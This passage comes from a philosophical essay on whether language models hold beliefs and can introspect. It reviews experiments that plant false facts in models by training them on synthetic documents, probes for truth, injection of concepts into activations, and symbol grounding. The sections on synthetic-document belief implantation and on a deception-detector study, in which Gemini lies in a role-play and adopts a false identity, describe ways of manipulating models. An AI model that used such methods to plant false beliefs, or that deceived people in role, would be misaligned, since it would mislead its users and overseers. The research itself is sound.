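|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Usually | Often not | Usually |
| Direct edit | Seldom | No | Seldom |
| Training on documents | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Claims that plainly contradict basic knowledge were an exception, even after training on documents. Researchers trained Llama on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it actually weakens with the square. Llama used the false law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. On Schwitzgebel's account, Llama would be in between believing the law and not believing it.

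The model accepted that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league, which fits with nearly everything else it had learned. Its acceptance of a false law of gravity, which conflicts with much of what it had learned, was much more fragile. This difference is some evidence that the model's states affect one another, since we would expect it if a new claim has to fit with existing beliefs. A simpler explanation is that the original training text contained much more about gravity than about the golfer, so there was a stronger habit to overcome.

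The results for generality also need caution. The researchers based the documents on a detailed description of a world in which the claim was true, including some of its consequences, so some connections the model seemed to infer may have been in its training documents. The code for a smart oven is unlikely to have been in those documents, yet it still used the wrong temperature. The model also used a claim more widely after training on varied documents than after training on paraphrases of the description. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers left out those too ambiguous to classify, so the scores may make the tested model's opinions look more definite than they were.

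Robustness isn't obviously a mark of belief either. Shanahan and Helton require believers to respond to evidence, and a model that keeps a false belief after somebody explains the contradictions in it might seem to fail that requirement. But the model has in effect read 40,000 documents that support its view of cakes, while its opponent offers only arguments. A person in that position might reasonably hold out too. A better test would check whether the model changes its answer only in response to good arguments. In one run, a reasoning model trained on the same claim acknowledged that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F, and giving it more time to think made hardly any difference.

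The ordinary probe learned to separate true from false statements on general topics. For claims that came from prompts or documents, it usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter test on a smaller model. They gave the model 20 false and 20 true claims on different topics, added 20 topics on which it had received no new claims, and searched its activations for any pattern that separated true from false. They trained the probe on 59 topics and tested it on the remaining one. This probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the original training text ended.

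Even where the probe succeeded, the model may not have secretly disbelieved the claim. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected traces of those words. The ordinary probe has the opposite weakness, because it classified claims from prompts as true even though the model often abandoned those claims when challenged.

Later work tried to combine the convenience of a prompt with the effects of training. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes training a model on documents that agreed with facts stated at the beginning of its input.

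*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that the resulting beliefs were stronger than those from a prompt alone, but still gave way when someone challenged them over several turns.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

The content requirement applies to concepts as well as facts. Suppose a model explains that nobody can know something false, and then says that Ana knew the shop was open when it was shut. It has explained "know" correctly but hasn't connected the explanation with a simple case. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this kind of failure *potemkin understanding* and describe it as pervasive. They argue that a model can correctly answer "keystone" questions, which are supposed to show that somebody understands a concept, and still not understand it.

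If students who can define a concept can usually apply it, but models that can define it often can't, then a good definition is weaker evidence of mastery in a model than in a student. Ullman makes a similar point about false-belief tasks.

However, a single misapplication doesn't show that the model gave the definition without understanding it. Someone who can explain what a sonnet is might still write one with thirteen lines because they lost count. How serious a model's failures are depends on how often they happen, whether people who give the same definition make them too, whether the model can recognise its mistake, and whether applying the concept takes some other skill, such as counting. Even a model that fails often could partly grasp the concept.

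### Four standards for a belief inside a model

The probes in the cake experiments were supposed to find what a model takes to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for judging whether what such a probe finds is a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein focus on a model's internal states because its behaviour gives less evidence of belief than a person's does. For example, we can find out how confident people are by offering them bets, but a model can't collect winnings and may not want them. Researchers can, however, read and alter a model's activations exactly.

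*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right about things the model ought to know. If true beliefs don't help explain why the model does well, there is little reason to attribute beliefs to it. But accuracy on one set of sentences can mislead. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe that seemed to detect whether a model took sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probe's accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent. The probe had evidently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

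*Coherence* means that a model's belief-like state respects logical connections and doesn't depend on wording. If a model strongly believes that Paris is in France, it should strongly disbelieve that Paris isn't. It should believe "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" equally strongly. Coherence isn't enough to make the state a belief, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could be fairly coherent too.

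*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects such as cities and numbers. There is some evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern for truth could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein defend uniformity mainly because it makes beliefs easier for us to find, so a model without it might still track the truth in a more complicated way.

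*Use* means that the state helps determine what the model writes. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could alter the activations for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the probe reads them as false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it had been using the belief. In a simpler experiment of this kind, Marks and Tegmark altered activations and checked whether the model still judged statements correctly.

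Like McCarthy's criteria, these standards apply to beliefs as a set and don't require the model to have the concept of belief. They are also useful for assessing new studies, such as Lee's (2026) *When Language Describes the Impossible*, which examined whether a small model, Gemma 3 4B, registers contradictions. Lee wrote 85 statements in 17 groups, each containing one problematic case, three variations on it and a similar statement that made sense. In one group, the problematic case described a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle, and the sensible statement described a square drawn inside a circle. When asked to classify the statements, Gemma labeled 58 of them paradoxes, including 8 of the 17 that made sense.

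A probe that used the activations from just before Gemma answered did better, distinguishing the statements that made sense from the others with a balanced accuracy of 0.79 (guessing would give 0.5). Classifiers given only the length or wording of the statements did little better than guessing.

This is a modest result by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The probe was reasonably accurate, but it measured whether statements made sense, which isn't the same as whether Gemma believed them. The study doesn't test coherence directly, since it never checks whether Gemma's states are consistent with the connections between statements. There is some evidence of uniformity, because Lee always tested the probe on groups that weren't in its training data, but there were only 17 groups, and all the statements that made sense had the same role in them. There is no evidence of use, because Lee didn't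 alter the activations. Gemma may have contained information about contradictions that didn't affect its answers, which would fit with how bad many of those answers were.

The cake experiments have the same gap. Llama's activations and behaviour both changed after it read the documents, but nobody altered the activations alone to see whether the oven code would change too.

### Keeping track of what characters believe

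A model that reads about Maxi and his chocolate also has to represent what somebody else believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) attributes this ability to "lookbacks", in which a model retrieves information from earlier in a text when needed. False-belief scores don't show whether the model works out what the character thinks or only recognises a familiar type of story, but this kind of research can address that question.

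The most informative experiment would alter only the part of the activations that seems to record whether Maxi saw his mother move the chocolate. If the model then changed its answer about where Maxi *thinks* the chocolate is, but not about where it *is*, the model would be connecting what Maxi saw with what he believes, and distinguishing both from the chocolate's actual location. That would strongly support the claim that the model meets part of the word requirement.

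It would be much weaker evidence that the model has beliefs of its own. A novelist keeps track of what dozens of characters believe without sharing their beliefs, and a model might do so without believing anything. The connections here are between Maxi's beliefs and what Maxi saw, whereas the content requirement concerns connections between the model's own states.

### Whether a model ought to be consistent

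All these tests treat inconsistency as a sign that something is wrong. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether a model is obliged to be consistent at all. A person with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because she falls short of a standard that applies to her, while something to which no such standard applies, such as a toaster, is *arational*.

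Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model that has only learned to predict text has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Their reason is that a belief is defective if it is false. If I believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant and I'm not, something is wrong with my belief, but there would be nothing wrong with my imagining it. The states inside such a model serve to help it predict text, so a false representation of the world that helped it do this would not be defective. They add that the model's training text is full of contradictions, so there is no reason to require the model to be consistent.

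Developers usually train assistants further, partly by rewarding truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues think this training can give the model's states the function of being true, and that the states must then be consistent, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. They admit that human raters can reward only answers they believe are true.

The argument about models that only predict text may also apply to people. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people keep track of the truth as a means to that end. If a state's only function were what it was selected for, a false belief that helped someone have children would be fulfilling its function. Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why truth is the standard for our beliefs but only a means for the model's states.

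They also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes something. We ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities that the model gives to every way of saying yes, which we can call a(p), and every way of saying no, d(p). Evasive answers don't count. The strength of the belief is then

c(p) = a(p) / (a(p) + d(p))

Suppose we ask a model whether the meeting is on Tuesday, and it gives "yes" and similar answers a total probability of 0.6, and "no" and similar answers 0.2. The strength of its belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Suppose we then ask whether the meeting is *not* on Tuesday, and it gives each group of answers 0.4. That belief has a strength of 0.5. The two strengths should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.25.

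This matters to anyone who aims at the truth. We can score a set of beliefs by subtracting each belief's strength from 1 if it is true and from 0 if it is false, then squaring the results and adding them up. A lower score is better. The table compares the model's beliefs with a pair whose strengths add up to 1.

| Strength of "on Tuesday" and "not on Tuesday" | Score if the meeting is on Tuesday | Score if it isn't |
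|---|---|---|
| 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 0.625 and 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

The second pair is more accurate whichever day the meeting is. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that whenever a set of beliefs breaks the rules of probability, some other set is more accurate no matter what turns out to be true. So a model that aims at the truth has a reason to make its beliefs consistent, while one that only imitates contradictory text doesn't.

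The measure covers only what the model reveals in its answers, so it won't work for a model that lies. It also doesn't show why a model is inconsistent. An assistant whose developers rewarded truthfulness has still learned from contradictory text, so its contradictions may come from faulty reasoning or be copied from that text. To distinguish the two, Hofweber and colleagues suggest training a model from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. If the model contradicted itself after training on only consistent text, the text couldn't be the cause. In related work with such controlled text, the strength of the model's beliefs seemed to vary with how contradictory the text was, but the model revised its beliefs much worse than an ideal reasoner would.

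A requirement of consistency would also apply to a model that researchers had edited. The model didn't choose to believe that Prince had another brother, and the edit gave it no reasons to believe it. But if it now does, and truth is the standard for its beliefs, it ought also to accept that Nicholas has a brother.

### Beliefs that change with the prompt

A model can also seem inconsistent because it is playing a part. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe a prompt that casts Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent who knows about a security breach. When the President asks whether the documents are safe, Gemini's reply assures him that they are and describes the agent snapping to attention and meeting his eye. The answer is a lie given the facts in the prompt, but Gemini seems to be writing fiction. When the researchers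 asked several models directly whether such prompts were likely to come from real users, the more capable ones generally answered that they were not.

A different prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. The researchers found it very hard to talk Gemini out of this without strong evidence or unusually forceful prompts. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had no such effect, and models playing parts like the secret service agent almost always described themselves correctly once told the role-play was over. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If Gemini had just been following its instructions very faithfully, the instruction to pretend should have worked just as well.

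The persuasive prompts about cakes had a weaker effect on Llama, which often gave up the claim under pressure. So we can't assume either that a prompt changes a model's beliefs or that it only gives the model a role. If each conversation produces a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, Gemini doesn't contradict itself by saying in one conversation that it comes from Google and in another that it is Qwen.

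Herrmann and Levinstein's standards apply to a model at a particular moment and leave open how its beliefs should be related over time. A fair test of consistency would therefore put all the connected questions to the model in the same context. Beliefs can be connected even if they last only as long as a prompt does. If Llama believes a prompt about cakes, its oven code, bakery safety rules and maintenance budget should all change when the prompt appears and change back when it is gone.

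## Whether a model's reports about itself are connected to its states

After Llama was trained on thousands of documents about baking cakes at 450°F, it could have written "I believe cakes bake at 450°F", a sentence that is partly about Llama itself. But a model can learn where "I believe" usually occurs from the many human sentences in its training text, whatever its own states are. Fluent use of the phrase is therefore weak evidence that the model is reporting a state. A report is better evidence of a connection to the model's states if it changes when the state it describes changes, and if nobody could have worked it out from the training text alone.

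Reports of belief are especially hard to test, because people can often answer "Do you believe it's raining?" by looking out of the window. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) mentions the philosopher Alex Byrne's view that we find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true. A model that did this would write "I believe the meeting is on Tuesday" whenever it took the meeting to be on Tuesday. Its report would depend on its belief, but it wouldn't need to examine its own states. Most experiments are therefore better evidence about self-reports in general than about "I believe" in particular.

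### The poem and the thermometer

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini couldn't have done. Comșa and Shanahan concluded that the description imitated the way people describe their writing.

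They propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Their second example meets this condition. A model's *sampling temperature* controls how random its choice of words is. At a low temperature, Gemini's answer cited the consistency and focus of its recent responses and concluded that its temperature was probably low. The answer was correct, and the low temperature had helped produce the consistency it cited. When they repeated the question at a high temperature, Gemini's answer was wrong.

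In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this demands too little. Suppose somebody takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can correctly report that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but he hasn't introspected. They require *privileged access*, meaning that a system learns about its state more reliably than an outsider could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less. The system can still make mistakes.

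They then asked four models to write a sentence and judge their own temperature. Whatever the actual setting, the models' answers were nearly always high for a "crazy" sentence and low for a factual one. The models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either. Their answers reflected the sort of text a high temperature tends to produce, but apparently not their own setting.

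### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access in *Looking Inward* by comparing two models. They asked a model questions such as what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount …". If it would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They trained one model on many examples of its own behaviour, and a second model on just as many examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model had relied only on those examples, the second should have predicted the first model's answers equally well.

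Llama 70B and GPT-4o each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 36.6 per cent for Llama's predictions of it. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without asking it anything about itself. Afterwards, its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time.

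This advantage was limited to simple tasks. The models couldn't predict features of longer responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when asked "Are you sure?"

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict the second letter of its answer by working out the answer internally and then picking out that letter. Similarly, a person could find out how she would finish a rhyme by finishing it silently. That is privileged access, since other people can't run through her thoughts for her. But it tells her what she would say without requiring her to think about any of her own states.

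A model may also predict itself well because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 models that had no special training in self-prediction. They asked each model which of two sentences was better English and compared its answer with the probabilities it gave to the sentences. A model's answers generally matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict.

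Results from 2026 still conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeated the comparison between self-trained and cross-trained models with two small models, and found that each could learn to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that leading models have privileged access to how they would behave. Both could be right, since they used different tasks and models. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks in favourable conditions, but isn't universal or reliable.

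### Asking about a planted thought

Researchers can test self-reports more directly by changing a model's state and asking the model about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several versions of Anthropic's Claude. He recorded a model's activations as he asked it to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activations for other words. The remaining pattern stood for the concept of bread. He then told the model that he might inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. He added the pattern to the model's activations on some trials and nothing on others.

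Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced, succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials at the best injection strength and layer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, because a model that had already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. To check that injections didn't simply make the model say yes, he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which it would normally answer no, and it didn't say yes more often.

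Sometimes the injected concept appeared in a model's answer even though the model reported detecting nothing. When the concept was the ocean, one answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even successful reports often included details that Lindsey couldn't verify, such as how the thought felt, and he warns that models may have made these up.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend on the state it describes, and this dependence must not go through anything the model has already written. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, not just put the state into words. If an injection pushed a model towards the word "love", the model might complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without first recognising anything about itself. The question about detecting a thought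 was meant to make this less likely, but Lindsey says his experiments don't demonstrate the fourth criterion directly.

### Something odd, probably an apple

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts and two large open-weight models. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) used a similar method with models that take both images and text. The table gives the two large models' results at their best layers, which sometimes differed between noticing and naming.

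| Model | Reports an injection | Names the right concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | At least about 20% | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 in 50 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61% | 3.3% | None |

The last three models detected injections much more often than they correctly identified the injected concept. About three quarters of the wrong concepts Qwen3-235B named were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They compare this to the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's theory of human introspection, and suggest that people too may detect that something has happened in their minds and then make up what it was.

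When the models did name the right concept, the injection may only have made them more likely to say that word. As a control, *Did I See It or Think It?* asked models to say the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma-3-27B named the injected concept more often when asked about its thoughts than in the control, so a greater tendency to say the word doesn't fully explain its answers. None of the other models that followed the control instruction showed this difference.

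The controls also cast doubt on the model's reports of noticing injected thoughts. In some layers, injections made Qwen3-235B as likely to say that *another* model had an injected thought as to say that it had one itself. Even in a layer where it reported injected thoughts more often in itself than in another model, at one injection strength it said on 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald still think it has some ability to detect them, but a single "yes" is poor evidence that it has detected one.

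Singh and colleagues tested whether models recognise that a concept has been injected into their activations or merely notice that something is unusual. They added trials in which nothing was injected but the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with public weights often reported injections in these trials too, even when the researchers had explained the difference. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models, so Opus 4.1 could still do better.

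Injection is also unnatural, and a model might report it through a mechanism it doesn't use for other reports. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) provides some evidence against this. In models trained to report simple internal signals, the components used to report injected signals also contributed moderately to reporting signals that arose naturally.

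### The states a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the internal states that a model's reports depend on. For each word, they found the pattern of activation that, on average over a thousand texts, makes a model more likely to say that word at some point. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, compares these states to the part of our mental activity that we can describe and control.

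In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "rugby", the model answered "rugby".

That may seem unsurprising, since they had chosen the patterns for their effect on what the model says. They therefore took a fuller representation of each concept, found by Lindsey's method, and split it into the part made up of these patterns and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but swapping it moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest at equal strength. Much of what a model represents about a concept therefore seems to have little direct effect on what it reports.

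The same patterns also affected the model's reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, but it answered 6 when the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant". Neither word appeared in the question or the answer. The model therefore reasons with states it can also report, as we would expect if those states were beliefs.

But a model's report can also fail to match what guides its writing. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone judging what language the model took the passage to be in would need to look at both its reports and its writing to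 notice the mismatch.

### Reports about beliefs and intentions

One experiment asked models about something like their beliefs. Researchers gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome, and measured from their activations whether the old information or the new was stronger. After seeing some examples, the models predicted the result of this measurement correctly between 42 and 54 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the names "France" and "Rome", before the model had processed them any further, were right between 50 and 57 per cent of the time. The models may have used some access to their own states, but they could have done as well without it.

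Lindsey had more success with a question about the past. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation where it made no sense, then asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally said it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before that word, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the model's earlier activations. Researchers could test a claim like "I thought it was Tuesday" in the same way.

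A question can also change what it is supposed to measure. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) asked agents about their surroundings, such as whether a door was open, separately from asking them to choose a move. It points out that the question may bring out information the agent didn't use when it chose. "I believe the door is open" could then be true of the agent when it answers but not explain its earlier move.

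*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that models trained on such reactions picked up the beliefs those reactions expressed, and that in two of three areas these beliefs predicted how the models behaved in other tests. So a sentence that a model learned from people may still be true of the model.

### Being connected and being understood

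A smoke alarm that played a recording of "I believe there is a fire" whenever it detected smoke would usually be right, but it would understand "believe" no better than Brandom's parrot understands "red". Singh and colleagues make a similar point about injections. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could detect many injections without representing anything about itself. None of the injection experiments tests whether a model meets the word requirement.

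Someone can also understand a word but apply it unreliably to herself. People often explain their own behaviour wrongly, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, but we still think they know what "because I thought" means. In Sellars's story about Jones, Dick understands talk of thoughts when he still has to infer his own from his behaviour. A model could likewise be good at explaining what Ana believes about the meeting, and why, but bad at reporting its own states. We would then have reason to distrust what it writes about itself, but this wouldn't justify denying that it understands "believe".

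Researchers could test both together by changing whether a model takes the meeting to be on Tuesday, without changing the conversation, and then asking the model what it believes. If its report also changed, they could ask it what would show that it was wrong, whether Ana must agree, and what it believed before.

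## The argument that words need a tie to the world

A smoke alarm that plays "I believe there is a fire" can do nothing else with the word "believe", while a language model can say what follows from "Ana believes the shop is open", what would show that Ana is wrong, and how believing differs from knowing. But some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a system could get all these connections right and still understand nothing, because it has tied its words only to other words.

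This demand for grounding concerns whether any of the system's words are about shops, people or anything else outside the language, while the prerequisite view concerns how many concepts the system has and how well they fit together. A toddler with thirty words might meet the demand while lacking most of the web of concepts, and a language model might have most of the web without meeting the demand.

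### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to push back, going only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. Searle argued that he still wouldn't understand any Chinese, and that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it too only follows rules about the shapes of symbols.

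Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of the system, and that he, the rules and the characters together might understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. That isn't decisive, because his critics can say that the memorised rules would produce an understanding of Chinese that he had no access to. Other critics suggested putting the room inside a robot with cameras, but Searle said the cameras would only bring him more symbols.

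In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*, the problem of how symbols can mean something to the system that uses them and not only to the people who read them. He compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each string of characters leads the learner only to more characters. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but only because she knows what the world is like and what people tend to write about. Someone learning Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone would have nothing to go on. Harnad proposed that a learner ties some words to the world by learning to sort things by how they look, sound or feel, and then builds up the meanings of other words from those.

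The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in 2020. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and then answers in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with some sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus would be no help, because it has never encountered bears or sticks. They also thought it couldn't pick out a coconut from a heap of objects, however well it used the word.

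The bear is no longer a good example, because current language models can suggest things to do with sticks. They learn from the great deal people have written about bears and weapons, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. The coconut example is harder to dismiss, at least for text-only models, though many current models also process images. But Bender and Koller's argument doesn't depend on either example. They take meaning to be a relation between words and something outside language, and conclude that nobody could learn it from words alone.

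### How many words need a tie

Harnad doesn't think every word needs its own tie to the world. Someone who knows the words "glee", "another" and "misfortune" can learn what "Schadenfreude" means from the definition "glee at another's misfortune". In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne, Harnad and colleagues (2008) asked how many words a learner must already know to learn all the others from a dictionary. They treated the dictionary as a network in which each word is a point, and an arrow runs from each word in a definition to the word being defined.

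Suppose a dictionary has only four words. It defines "know" by "believe" and "true", "believe" by "think" and "true", "think" by "believe", and "true" by "know". The definitions of "believe" and "think" use each other, and so do those of "true" and "know". A longer circle runs from "know" to "believe" to "true" and back to "know". A learner who knows none of the words can't learn any of them from the dictionary, but one who already knows the right two, such as "believe" and "true", can learn the rest.

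| Words the learner already knows | What she can learn from the definitions |
|---|---|
| believe, true | "Know" and "think", in either order |
| believe, know | "True" and "think", in either order |
| think, true | "Believe", and then "know" |
| think, know | "True", and then "believe" |
| believe, think | Nothing, because "true" and "know" each need the other |
| know, true | Nothing, because "believe" and "think" each need the other |

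She needs one word from "believe" and "think", and one from "true" and "know". Blondin Massé and colleagues describe each round of looking words up with a formula:

R(U) = U ∪ {v : N⁻(v) ⊆ U}

Here U is the set of words she knows and N⁻(v) is the set of words in the definition of v. In each round, she keeps the words she has and adds every word whose definition uses only words she already knows. If she starts with "think" and "know", the first round adds "true" and the second adds "believe". A *grounding set* is a set of words from which she can eventually learn the whole dictionary this way.

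Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when removing it would leave no circles. If a learner knows no word in some circle, she can't learn any word in it, because the definition of whichever one she learned first would contain the word before it in the circle, which she wouldn't know yet. If she knows at least one word in every circle, there is always an unknown word whose definition contains only words she knows. Otherwise every unknown word's definition would contain an unknown word, and since the dictionary is finite, following these words from definition to definition would eventually lead her back to one she had already passed. That would complete a circle of unknown words, which is impossible because she knows a word in every circle.

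Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, applied this to four English dictionaries. They removed the words that appeared in no definition, then repeated this with the remaining definitions until they could remove no more. They then looked for the smallest grounding set among the words that were left.

| Dictionary | Words | Words left after the removals | Smallest grounding set found |
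|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |

Finding the smallest set is very hard for a computer, so the sets for the two larger dictionaries are only close to the smallest possible. The researchers also ignored word order and grammatical words such as "if", and used only the first meaning of each word as a given part of speech. Still, for each dictionary, a learner who knew the words in the set, between 1 and 2 per cent of the total, could in principle learn the rest from definitions. The researchers think people almost certainly do not learn one such set from experience and everything else from definitions. More likely, people keep combining the two throughout their lives.

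These results don't show that a learner needs any particular word, so they don't support the claim that nobody could understand "believe" without first understanding "true". In the four-word dictionary she can do without "true" if she has "know", and each real dictionary has a vast number of different smallest sets. The results also depend on how each dictionary's editors worded the definitions.

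The most basic words in a dictionary are also not mostly names for things we can see and touch, though we might expect them to be if they tie the language to the world. In all four dictionaries, the large group of interconnected words at the centre was no more concrete on average than the words outside the reduced dictionary, although people use the central words more often and learn them earlier. In *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025) studied eight dictionaries and used software to turn the definitions into networks of concepts, partly to deal with words that have several meanings. As they reduced these networks, the remaining concepts became more abstract. But they had to reject many definitions, mainly because different ones ended up with the same label. They give "belief" as an example of the lowest level of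 concreteness, and "apple" and "banana" as examples of the highest.

The proof about circles applies only to a learner who can't learn a word until she understands everything in its definition. Sellars rejected a similar assumption when he argued that a child can build up several colour concepts at once from habits that are not yet concepts. A language model also learns words together, by adjusting to how people use them. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues accept that people pick up some words from context, but they insist that meaning can't consist entirely of associations between words. That is the claim in dispute, and they assume it in their study of dictionaries rather than proving it.

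Harnad returned to the question in *Language Writ Large* (2024), a paper about ChatGPT. He denied that ChatGPT understands what it writes, because its words have no direct connection to things and depend on the connections that human writers have made. But he also said that nobody understands how it can do so much without a direct connection. One of his guesses is that with enough text, the pattern of the sentences begins to resemble the pattern of what they describe.

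### Meaning from relations between concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that Bender and Koller assume that words get their meaning from what they refer to. The phrase "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful, for example, although no such machine can exist. Most of us picture a postage stamp as a small piece of printed paper, but we would also accept one made of clear glass, or one larger than a house for posting very large packages. Roughly, something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered, so the concept depends on its relations to payment, letters and delivery. A model that connects these concepts in the right way has acquired an important part of the concept of a stamp.

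Piantadosi and Hill accept that reference can matter, but they regard it as only one part of a concept's role, and some concepts lack it. People meant something by "water" before they knew that it was H₂O, and their concept became richer when they found out. The octopus may likewise have a poor concept of a coconut rather than none. Piantadosi and Hill also argue that text is good evidence of how concepts are related, because people used those concepts when they wrote it. Similarly, astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them.

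The examples show that not every meaningful word needs something to refer to, but Harnad already accepts this. We understand "perpetual motion machine" because we understand "motion" and "machine". To refute him, Piantadosi and Hill would need an example of a language whose words were meaningful even though none of them had a tie to the world.

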